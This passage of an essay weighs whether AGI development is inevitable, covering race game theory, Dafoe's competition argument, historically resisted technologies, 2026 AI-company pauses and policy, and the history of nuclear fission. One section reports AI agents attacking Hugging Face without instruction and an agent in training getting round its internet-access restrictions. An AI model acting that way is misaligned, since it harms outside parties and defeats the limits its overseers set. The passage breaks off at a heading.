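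Borretti argues that China can understand the danger of superintelligence as well as anyone, in response to the claim that China will build it if the West does not. If he is right about the danger, the two countries are in the second situation, where restraint is in both their interests. They would still need to trust or check on each other. And a government that thought the risk was only 5 per cent would want to build even if the other had stopped.

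People who know the technology well disagree widely about the risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*, Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. An article in the magazine Persuasion, written in reply to a call for a treaty against superintelligence, dismisses the idea that machines would decide to exterminate humanity as "preposterous". It adds that a ban could deprive people of vaccines and other defences against real threats. Governments that agreed with the article would have little reason to want a ban, though this doesn't show that a ban would fail.

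The table also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If a race made both sides careless and raised the risk from 20 to 35 per cent, joining it would give −35, which is worse than the −30 from pausing alone.

### Dafoe's account of competition

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the competition argument a more general form. He set it out in a 2015 academic article and explained it to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in February 2025. The article was about technological determinism, which few scholars still defended. Historians and sociologists who studied particular inventions closely kept finding that people's decisions had shaped them, and concluded that a bicycle or an aeroplane could have turned out differently.

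Dafoe thinks such studies are right about the details but miss patterns that appear only on a larger scale. He compares them to studies that explain ripples by wind and thrown stones. Someone who compared sea levels around the world would notice that they follow the Moon, and would be right even without knowing how the Moon could move water.

Dafoe's proposed mechanism is selection among societies. People can use a new technology or ignore it, but every society needs resources, and most have had neighbours who might attack. If one group gains an advantage from the technology, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. Dafoe answers the older saying that technology merely opens a door by writing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Bertram had made a similar argument in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, though only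 a probabilistic one: more advanced technology raises a society's chance of surviving.

Open conflict can be rare while this happens, because governments foresee defeat and adapt in advance.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in 1603. They brought gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns, and for more than two centuries Japan largely went without modern weapons. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and cannon and promised to come back with more. Within fifteen years a revolution had replaced the shogunate, and the new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry. Gunsmiths had kept making firearms in small numbers, so Dafoe is exaggerating when he says that Japan forgot how to make them. But the country did fall far behind, and once the foreign ships came,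 it could no longer choose to go without modern weapons.

The same example shows that restraint can last a very long time when one authority governs all the rivals. No Japanese lord could gain an advantage by building up an arsenal, because the shogun would have stopped him. The policy failed when a power outside the shogun's control arrived. A worldwide agreement on AGI would have no outsiders, but nobody has ever enforced one on a technology this valuable.

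Competition can also be weak. Dafoe says that military rivalry has declined a lot in the modern era, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that the sea protected Japan for generations. On this account, technological determinism is true only when the technology gives a large advantage, rivals can use that advantage against those who refrain, and no common authority is strong enough to stop them. AGI would probably meet the first condition if its builders could control it. If they could not, as Borretti expects, it would give them no lasting advantage, and the only pressure to build it would come from rivals who believed otherwise.

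In applying the argument to AI, Dafoe considered the objection that AGI "is not foreordained" and that talking as if it were coming deprives citizens of their power to choose. He answered that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, so that they can direct their effort where the system won't fully counteract it. This advice about tactics is compatible with AGI never arriving. On his website, Dafoe gives only a "non-trivial chance" that AI will transform society within two decades.

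In the interview he also called global coordination between states almost a necessary and sufficient condition for AI to turn out well, because a coordinated world could deploy AI only as far as was safe. Such a world could also decide not to build AGI. He joined DeepMind partly because he thinks the ideas and character of a few people matter enormously at critical moments. If he is right, competition may set the general direction, but a few executives and presidents may still have considerable influence over when AGI is built.

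### Many builders, one rule

The more people try to build AGI, the less any one of them reduces the chance of it being built by giving up. Suppose that each builder has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding over some period, independently of the others. With two builders, the chance that both fail is 0.9² = 0.81, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent. With fifty, the chance that all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. To keep that chance down to 10 per cent with fifty builders, each would need a chance of only about 0.2 per cent.

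This calculation assumes that the builders succeed or fail independently, which a shared rule would change. Suppose there is an even chance that governments adopt a rule that stops all fifty. Each builder's chance of success then halves to 5 per cent. Fifty independent builders with a 5 per cent chance each would still produce at least one success 92 per cent of the time. When one rule might stop them all, the figure is about 50 per cent, because half the time nobody continues.

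A rule with gaps achieves much less. If the rule doesn't bind five of the fifty, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of those five succeeds even if governments adopt it. The overall chance that someone succeeds rises from 50 to about 70 per cent.

A shared supplier can constrain laboratories as a shared rule would. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells commercially. Fifty laboratories that depend on those chips don't have independent chances of building artificial general intelligence, because they would all face the same obstacle if a few governments restricted the supply. Chips already sold would still work, however, and restrictions give excluded countries a reason to build their own chip factories, as China is trying to do.

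### Few builders now, possibly more later

Borretti thinks the number of builders is already small enough to control. He points to the concentration of companies and money, and says that only the United States and China are in the race and that even Europe is irrelevant. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which a country as poor as North Korea managed to build. He adds that the AI companies have little political power to resist regulation.

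His count of two frontier companies is too low. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026, and several Chinese companies also train advanced models. But even ten or fifteen large companies in two countries are few enough for governments to inspect. He is less convincing about political power, because AI companies need little influence of their own while the American president opposes regulation.

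The counterargument is that more people will build AGI as costs fall. Dafoe makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs. Researchers knew the basic methods behind neural networks long before they could use them well, because computing was too expensive. Once computing becomes very cheap, he argues, "any PhD student can experiment", and somebody is likely to find what earlier researchers missed.

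Suppose AGI costs $500 billion when it first becomes feasible and the cost halves every two years. After ten years it would cost about $16 billion, which many governments and large companies could afford. After twenty it would cost about $500 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Borretti's argument may therefore be right today but no longer hold in 2046. If so, it supports banning AGI soon more than it supports expecting a ban to last for ever.

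When companies publish their models, as DeepSeek in China has done repeatedly, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. But downloading a model does not provide the chips, data and engineers needed to train a better one. Open models therefore add far more users than developers of new models, unless the models become good enough to do the research themselves.

Costs are also falling partly because of the investment that a ban would restrict. Chips become cheaper because manufacturers sell enormous numbers of them and spend the proceeds on developing better ones. A ban that covered chip production as well as training would slow the fall in costs. It would do little to slow improvements in algorithms, which researchers can make with modest equipment and publish anywhere.

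### Technologies that people have held back

Borretti also answers the claim that AGI is too valuable for anyone to refuse. He argues that ordinary people would not receive the benefits of superintelligence because humanity would lose control of it. He adds that societies already forgo valuable technologies because they fear the risks, citing nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere". He is wrong about nuclear power, since France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors and China is building more of them than any other country.

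The general point holds despite the bad example, but only some refusals are relevant to AGI. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, provides a useful test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A resisted temptation is a case in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. Giving up a product that would have lost money does not count.

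| Technology | Who refrained | Main reasons | How long | Exceptions and breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Scientists almost everywhere; dozens of governments banned it | Frequent failures in animals, moral objections | Since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 | None confirmed |
| Heritable gene editing | Most scientists and governments | Unknown harm to children and their descendants | Since the CRISPR editing method appeared in 2012 | Three children in China |
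| Supersonic airliners | The United States over land; all airlines since 2003 | Noise, fuel costs, few customers | American ban from 1973; President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 | Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 |
| Nuclear power | Austria, Italy, Germany and some others | Fear of accidents, waste, cost | Austria since 1978, Italy since 1990, Germany since 2023 | Many countries never refrained |
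| Biological weapons | Nearly every state | Revulsion, doubtful military value, fear of spread | Treaty in force since 1975 | The Soviet Union and Iraq |

Human cloning is the clearest example of restraint. In 2002 a company called Clonaid claimed to have produced a cloned baby but gave no evidence, and nobody has confirmed a case since. But people had little reason to try. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, so early human experiments would probably have ended in miscarriages and sick children. Most people who want a child have other ways to have one, and a country without human cloning would not fall behind its rivals.

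Gene editing is more tempting because it might one day prevent inherited disease, and the equipment is cheap. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed. A norm that survives a breach might not be enough for AGI, because a ban meant to keep AGI from ever existing would fail the first time someone built it.

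Supersonic airliners largely fail the AI Impacts test. Their noise harmed people on the ground and led American regulators to ban supersonic flights over land. But airlines also lost interest for commercial reasons, because Concorde burned a lot of fuel and few passengers could afford it. If such aircraft had been as profitable as AI companies hope to be, manufacturers would have fought harder against the rules.

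Some countries have rejected nuclear power despite its economic value. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, then voted in 1978 not to switch it on. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, although neighbouring France kept using its own. Economic competition therefore doesn't force every country to adopt every useful technology. But these refusals didn't stop other countries from using nuclear power, and Germany could use coal, gas, wind and imported electricity instead, whereas a government that gave up AGI might find no substitute.

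Biological weapons are the closest precedent for the military side of the argument. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and most states later joined a treaty that forbids developing or stockpiling such weapons. The United States gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and its generals doubted the value of weapons that might infect their own troops. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty had no inspectors who could check their claim.

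Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, describes many cases beyond these five in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States abandoned nuclear-powered cruise missiles and aircraft. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In a forum comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidates, many of which needed further study.

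Some of his examples are doubtful. He writes that electric cars lost their early share of the American market because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. But electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. Dafoe suspects that people often exaggerate how easily technology could have taken another path, and in this case petrol cars probably had a large advantage in performance, whatever their image. Teller's bomb is also weak evidence, because it is hard to think of a military use that smaller bombs could not serve.

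Maas argues that the historical record makes people too pessimistic about restraint, because they remember the weapons that states built better than the ones states abandoned. When people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. He finds that in a few cases states held back because of public pressure, treaty commitments or concern about the risks. These cases are good evidence against the claim that restraint never happens, but they do not show how often people resist a strong temptation. Estimating that would also require counting the cases in which they gave in.

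Maas also acknowledges that AI differs from the projects that states gave up. Those projects often needed many years of unprofitable work, one institution usually controlled them, and some of them disgusted the public. AI already earns money, and no single institution controls the field. His list of abandoned projects includes an early attempt at "machines that think", a ten-year American military programme that lost its funding in the early 1990s. Other people continued the research, and AI recovered.

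Weapons treaties may also be a poor guide because AI has so many uses. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) finds AI more like electricity or the combustion engine, which made many other things possible, than like any particular weapon. Governments can outlaw anthrax bombs without giving up medicine, but no country has permanently given up electricity. A ban on AGI would not have to cover all AI, but it would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden systems. That line is harder to draw when companies approach AGI by improving products that people already use.

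A decision not to build AGI would also have to last. Suppose a treaty against AGI has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving fifty years and about a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century. To have an even chance of lasting a century, the treaty would need a yearly risk of collapse below 0.7 per cent. The treaty banning biological weapons has been in force for 51 years, but the Soviet Union violated it for roughly the first third of that time.

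### Companies that paused in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

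OpenAI stopped again in September 2026, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. This pause was much broader and covered the company's most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

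These decisions cost money and no law required them, so competition does not force companies to continue whatever happens. But the pauses were responses to particular failures, not decisions to give up development, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only six days after restarting its largest run.

Anthropic's policy shows how competition can make a company less willing to pause AI development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). If two evenly matched companies followed this rule, both would continue, because neither would have a significant lead.

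On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to just the first step, the only one that did not involve slowing down. Altman promised to accept evaluators too, and Musk endorsed the essay.

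The Hindustan Times article reports two objections. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, and that their requests for government help were really requests for protection from competition. The founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, asked why a few dominant companies should set the rules for everyone. Sacks is right that any company can slow down by itself, but a company that does so alone falls behind, so this does not solve the problem Amodei described. Amodei wants at least a waiver from competition law, since regulators could otherwise treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion.

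Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, thinks the proposed slowdown mixes sincere worry with "crass self-interest". Goertzel has worked on AGI for decades and doesn't share the view that it would destroy humanity. He may be right about the motives, but mixed motives could make an agreement easier to reach. If a slowdown also protects the leading companies' position, they have two reasons to support it, though smaller companies then have a reason to break it.

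Slowing down is also much less than refusing to build AGI. Amodei wants time for better security and more research on controlling AI, and some supporters of a slowdown mainly hope to avoid careless mistakes. Developers could do all of this and still build superintelligence a few years later.

### Governments in 2026

The American government declined to restrain the companies by law. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and accused Amodei of helping China. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, none of which limits how capable a model may become. Another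 Associated Press report, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, says he promised the same day not to hold the technology back.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. After Wang's post in November, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pass a ban.

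Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. The bill also mainly targets superintelligence. AGI that fell short of superintelligence could be legal once the temporary pause ended, so even a successful ban might only delay it. And an American law would not bind Chinese companies. The statistician Will Fithian proposed that American companies stop training new frontier models at once and that the government negotiate a matching commitment from China.

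On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's own statement called the talks simply a dialogue on AI. The announcement included no limit on building AGI. Beijing had earlier denounced Amodei's proposal as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook", according to Goertzel, while Trump argued that only China would gain from a slowdown.

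Each government therefore suspects that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead. Even if both came to believe that the risk was as high as 20 per cent and preferred a joint pause, neither could safely pause alone, as the lower half of the table above shows. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Training runs may be harder to monitor than nuclear stockpiles. One proposal is to fit every AI training chip with a second system that records how its owner uses it, but this would take time to introduce, and anyone planning to cheat would have a reason to hide chips that lacked it.

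## What the history of nuclear fission shows

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into two lighter ones. Writers on AGI often cite its history because a leading physicist dismissed atomic power in 1933, and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Some take this as a warning against trusting experts who call AGI remote. Others compare the spread of nuclear weapons with that of AI. Knowing the outcome makes the sequence look more predictable than it was, so it helps to review what physicists knew at each stage before judging these comparisons.

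### Forecasts before the discovery

Physicists had known that atoms contain a great deal of energy since 1903, when Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Einstein's equation E = mc² and accurate atomic weights later allowed them to calculate how much. They disagreed about whether anyone could release this energy at will. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects many of their forecasts.

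| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | People will "inevitably" control atomic energy, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | People will eventually release usable amounts, but only after travelling to the Moon |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Efforts to release it are fruitless |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Researchers will learn to start explosive chain reactions |
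| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | Practical use seems more remote the more physicists learn |
| About 1938 | H. C. Dickinson, US National Bureau of Standards | "Possible, but unattainable practically" |

The forecasts did not become more accurate as the discovery approached. Bohr's mistaken forecast came less than three years before it. Vernadsky had been right fourteen years before Bohr's forecast, but he knew of no process that would release the energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy, a former colleague of Rutherford's, was just as confident and expected people to speed up radioactive decay. Nobody has found a useful way to do that, and fission is a different process. In 1922 the physicist F. W. Aston imagined driving an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back by turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium, which is fusion, but nobody has yet used fusion to power anything.

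The Soviet physicist Lev Landau made a more useful forecast in 1934. He thought atomic energy looked like science fiction with charged particles, but that "one is all set" if somebody finds a reaction started by neutrons that releases more neutrons. He identified the missing discovery without claiming that anyone would make it.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Accounts differ on what Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said about atomic power at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to The Times, as reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature, calls such hopes "the merest moonshine". Badash and colleagues quote a version in which he referred only to "the means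 at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. But in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, he adds that people will probably never control atomic energy well enough to make money from it.

Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933, but wrong if he meant that nobody would ever do it. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. With protons of a million electronvolts each, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released.

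Protons are a poor choice for this purpose because they are positively charged, like nuclei, so nuclei repel them. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, have no charge.

The historian John Jenkin, quoted by Backreaction, argues that Rutherford knew this and deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone "a new and devastating weapon". Around 1930 Rutherford had told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. But in a public lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could produce them in large numbers using little energy. He is unlikely to have said this publicly if he was trying to hide the prospect, and his calculations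 about protons are enough to explain what he said in 1933.

### Szilard's search for an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was in London when he read about the speech. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he thought of a chain reaction as he crossed Southampton Row. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain such a reaction.

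The journalist Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd, places this "literally the day after" Rutherford's remark. BBC's *A Point of View* puts it about two weeks after the report in The Times, and Atomic Archive quotes Szilard recalling that it happened in October. At that point he had not refuted Rutherford, because he did not know of any such element.

On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent that Szilard applied for in 1934. It describes a chain in which carbon and beryllium exchange single neutrons and bound pairs of neutrons. Each step would cause only one more, so the reaction would not grow. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction uses up energy instead of releasing it. An error in the published mass of helium had misled him by making beryllium look unstable. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium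 as possible fuels, but he removed the passage. Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time.

Szilard next wanted to test all 92 known elements one by one, but found no support. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office refused his patent in October 1935, and the Admiralty accepted it a few months later. Szilard gave it away to keep it secret. His next candidate, indium, failed too, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

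### Fission that nobody recognised

By then, physicists had been splitting uranium for more than four years without knowing it. In Rome in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group fired neutrons at uranium and found several new kinds of radioactivity. The products emitted electrons, and each emission raises the charge of a nucleus by one, so the group thought it might have made elements heavier than uranium.

Ida Noddack, a German chemist, objected that year that Fermi had not ruled out much lighter elements. She suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She was right, but she did no experiment to support the idea, and physicists believed that a neutron could only chip small fragments off a nucleus. In a later experiment, Fermi's group covered the uranium with aluminium foil to block its ordinary radiation, but the foil also stopped the fragments that would have revealed fission.

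In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying one of these products, which they took to be radium. They added barium, which behaves like radium chemically, and then tried to separate the two. The radioactivity stayed with the barium. A barium nucleus has little more than half the mass of a uranium nucleus, so the uranium must have split. Hahn and Strassmann found this so hard to believe that they wrote in their paper that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them.

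Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with him until she escaped to Sweden. Over Christmas, she and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron stretches the drop until the electric repulsion between its two ends tears it apart. They calculated from the lost mass that each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, whereas a chemical reaction releases only a few per atom. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

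Frisch detected the fragments on 13 January 1939. Physicists at Columbia University detected them on 25 January without knowing of his experiment, and groups in Washington and Baltimore followed on 28 January. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer at first gave him a supposed proof that it was impossible. Alvarez then showed him the evidence, and within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should release neutrons.

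### The multiplication factor

Whether fission could supply power or a bomb depended on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If one generation has 1,000 fissions, the next has 1,000k and the one after that has 1,000k². If k is 0.9, the reaction dies out after a total of about 1,000/(1 − 0.9) = 10,000 fissions. If k is exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate, as in a power station. If k is 2, a single fission leads to more than 10²⁴ in the eightieth generation, about the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb this takes less than a millionth of a second.

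To find k, physicists multiply the number of neutrons that each fission releases by the fraction of them that cause another fission. The rest escape through the surface or are absorbed by impurities or uranium without causing fission. In March and April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York gave an average of either 2 or 3.5 neutrons per fission, depending on the experiment. The correct value is about 2.5. For k to reach 1, half the neutrons would have to cause another fission if the average were 2, 40 per cent if it were 2.5, and 29 per cent if it were 3.5. Even after counting the neutrons, physicists didn't know whether enough of them would cause another fission in any practical arrangement of uranium.

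Before the neutron count, Fermi doubted that fission would release any neutrons. By Szilard's account, Fermi said "Nuts!" when he heard that Szilard wanted to keep the subject secret, and explained that neutrons and a chain reaction were only a remote possibility. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that a ten per cent chance isn't remote if it means they might die.

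Fermi's ten per cent estimate reflected his own uncertainty, because uranium released about 2.5 neutrons per fission whether or not anyone measured it. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and set up an experiment with Walter Zinn to look for the neutrons. They saw them in one afternoon, on 3 March.

It took longer to show that k could exceed 1. Fermi achieved this in Chicago on 2 December 1942, when k in his first reactor reached about 1.0006. He used graphite to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium, and the graphite had to be extremely pure. In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurements of 1941 made graphite look unsuitable, probably because his sample contained impurities. The German physicists turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and did not find a way to raise k above 1.

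In 1972 French scientists discovered that natural chain reactions had run in uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, about two billion years ago. Before this was known, Rutherford had reassured a friend that if atoms could disintegrate explosively, it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Frisch at first reasoned similarly that uranium deposits would not exist if chain reactions were possible.

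### From a memorandum to a bomb

In February 1939 Bohr suggested that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The rest is almost all uranium-238. The two are nearly identical chemically and differ in mass by about 1 per cent, so separating them is very difficult. Bohr thought that making enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take the efforts of an entire country.

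In March 1940 Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum at the University of Birmingham that changed the British government's view. They calculated that an explosive chain reaction could begin with about 600 grams of pure uranium-235. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly eighty times as much. But their estimate turned a vague possibility into an engineering problem, and an aircraft could carry even 50 kilograms.

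A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its report, and a visit by the physicist Mark Oliphant, helped persuade the Americans to build one. Their government's first grant for the research had been only $6,000. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, which was enormous for a scientific project but less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. It employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money paid for factories to separate uranium-235 and for reactors to make plutonium, the other material suitable for a bomb. The project's leaders tried several methods at once because they did not know which would work.

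### Whether each step was bound to happen

Uranium's ability to sustain a chain reaction did not depend on anything people did. Neither governments nor money could have removed that ability, or created it if uranium had released too few neutrons. Before 1939 it was uncertain only because nobody knew about it.

Other people would very probably have discovered fission if Hahn and Strassmann had not. The near misses are better evidence for this than the rapid replications of January 1939. By then physicists knew what to look for and needed only suitable equipment, which Fermi's group had in 1934 without discovering fission. In 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić, in Paris, had found a product of uranium that behaved like lanthanum, the element next to barium, but did not conclude that the uranium had split. At Berkeley, Alvarez's student Philip Abelson was already studying uranium under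 neutron bombardment. Several groups were examining the same puzzling substances, so they were unlikely to keep misinterpreting them for another ten years.

The timing depended much more on chance. If Fermi's group had left off the foil, or if someone had tested Noddack's suggestion, the discovery might have come in 1934 or 1935. Germany, Britain and other countries might then have entered the war after several years of weapons research.

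The idea of a chain reaction also occurred to more than one person. Landau described it in 1934, and John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering one since 1932–35. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces Szilard's version to an exchange of ideas between disciplines rather than to one person's sudden insight.

Sociologists have treated such cases as evidence that discoveries are inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and the theory of natural selection. Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought that many discoveries appear to have a single author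 only because rivals gave up when they learned that someone else had already succeeded. Of the 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber studied, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

These lists leave out whatever nobody discovered. In a simple model that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered in 1963, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three, a ratio of three to one, which is close to the 3.5 to one in Merton's sample. About 368 apples will have no hands on them. The record of multiple discoveries is therefore roughly what we would expect even if scientists had missed more than a third of the discoveries available to them.

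If everyone reached again each year, fewer than 1 per cent of the original apples would be left after five years. The model is therefore better evidence that people will eventually make a discovery than that they will make it by a particular date. It also assumes that there is something to discover. Many inventors have independently designed perpetual-motion machines, none of which worked. Multiple discovery is good evidence that fission would not have stayed hidden for long, but it can't show that a workable method of building AGI exists.

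Building a bomb by 1945 took much more than the discovery of fission. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all studied atomic weapons during the war, and none of them was close to having one when it ended. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, helped by plans that spies had taken from the American project. Britain, which had contributed scientists to that project, followed in 1952. Without the Manhattan Project, the first bomb would probably have come several years later. If the project had started even a year or two later, the war might have ended first, and Congress might not have paid for the factories in peacetime.

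An atomic bomb at some point in the twentieth century was much more likely. Several governments began research without waiting for proof that a bomb would work. Civilian reactors would also have made the remaining steps cheaper, because they produce plutonium as they run. The number of countries that have since built bombs is weaker evidence, because all of them knew that the Americans had succeeded and some had direct help.

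Some physicists tried to slow the spread of knowledge. In March 1939 Szilard wanted to withhold the discovery that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi agreed to go along with the majority. Then Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published the same finding, and the Columbia physicists published theirs. Szilard's plan failed because one capable group did not take part, and a treaty against AGI would have to overcome the same weakness. American physicists began to withhold results the following year, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that they had stopped publishing about fission, took this as a clue, and told Stalin.

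The Americans had hurried because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 their investigators in Europe had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project because of this. Competition with Germany had helped to start the project, but the work continued without a German rival.

### Fission as an argument against dismissing AGI

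Chivers asks readers to imagine living in the early 1930s, with Soddy saying that atomic energy could power or destroy cities and Rutherford calling it moonshine. He argues that someone who didn't know enough to decide between them should have been uncertain, and therefore somewhat frightened. He thinks the same applies to AI today, when its leading researchers disagree about whether it could kill everyone. He does not argue that AGI is inevitable, and he expects humanity will probably survive it.

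In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligence, noted that only three years before building a reactor, Fermi had been 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction was impossible. He argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it, so experts' lack of alarm is little reassurance.

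These examples show that a leading expert can dismiss a technology shortly before it arrives, but they don't show how often this happens. If experts dismissed 100 proposals and five later worked, historians would write about the five, and a layperson who trusted the experts would still have been right 95 times. AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake. Evans recalls in *Ways to think about AGI* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

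Fermi's estimate is also a doubtful example of an error. When a good forecaster gives events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them should happen, so a single success does not show that 10 per cent was too low. Fermi also investigated the possibility by setting up his own experiment to look for the neutrons.

Rutherford's case is more instructive because he was right about the method he was discussing, but the breakthrough came from a different one. Similarly, a proof that language models could never become AGI would not rule out other methods.

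### Evans's objection

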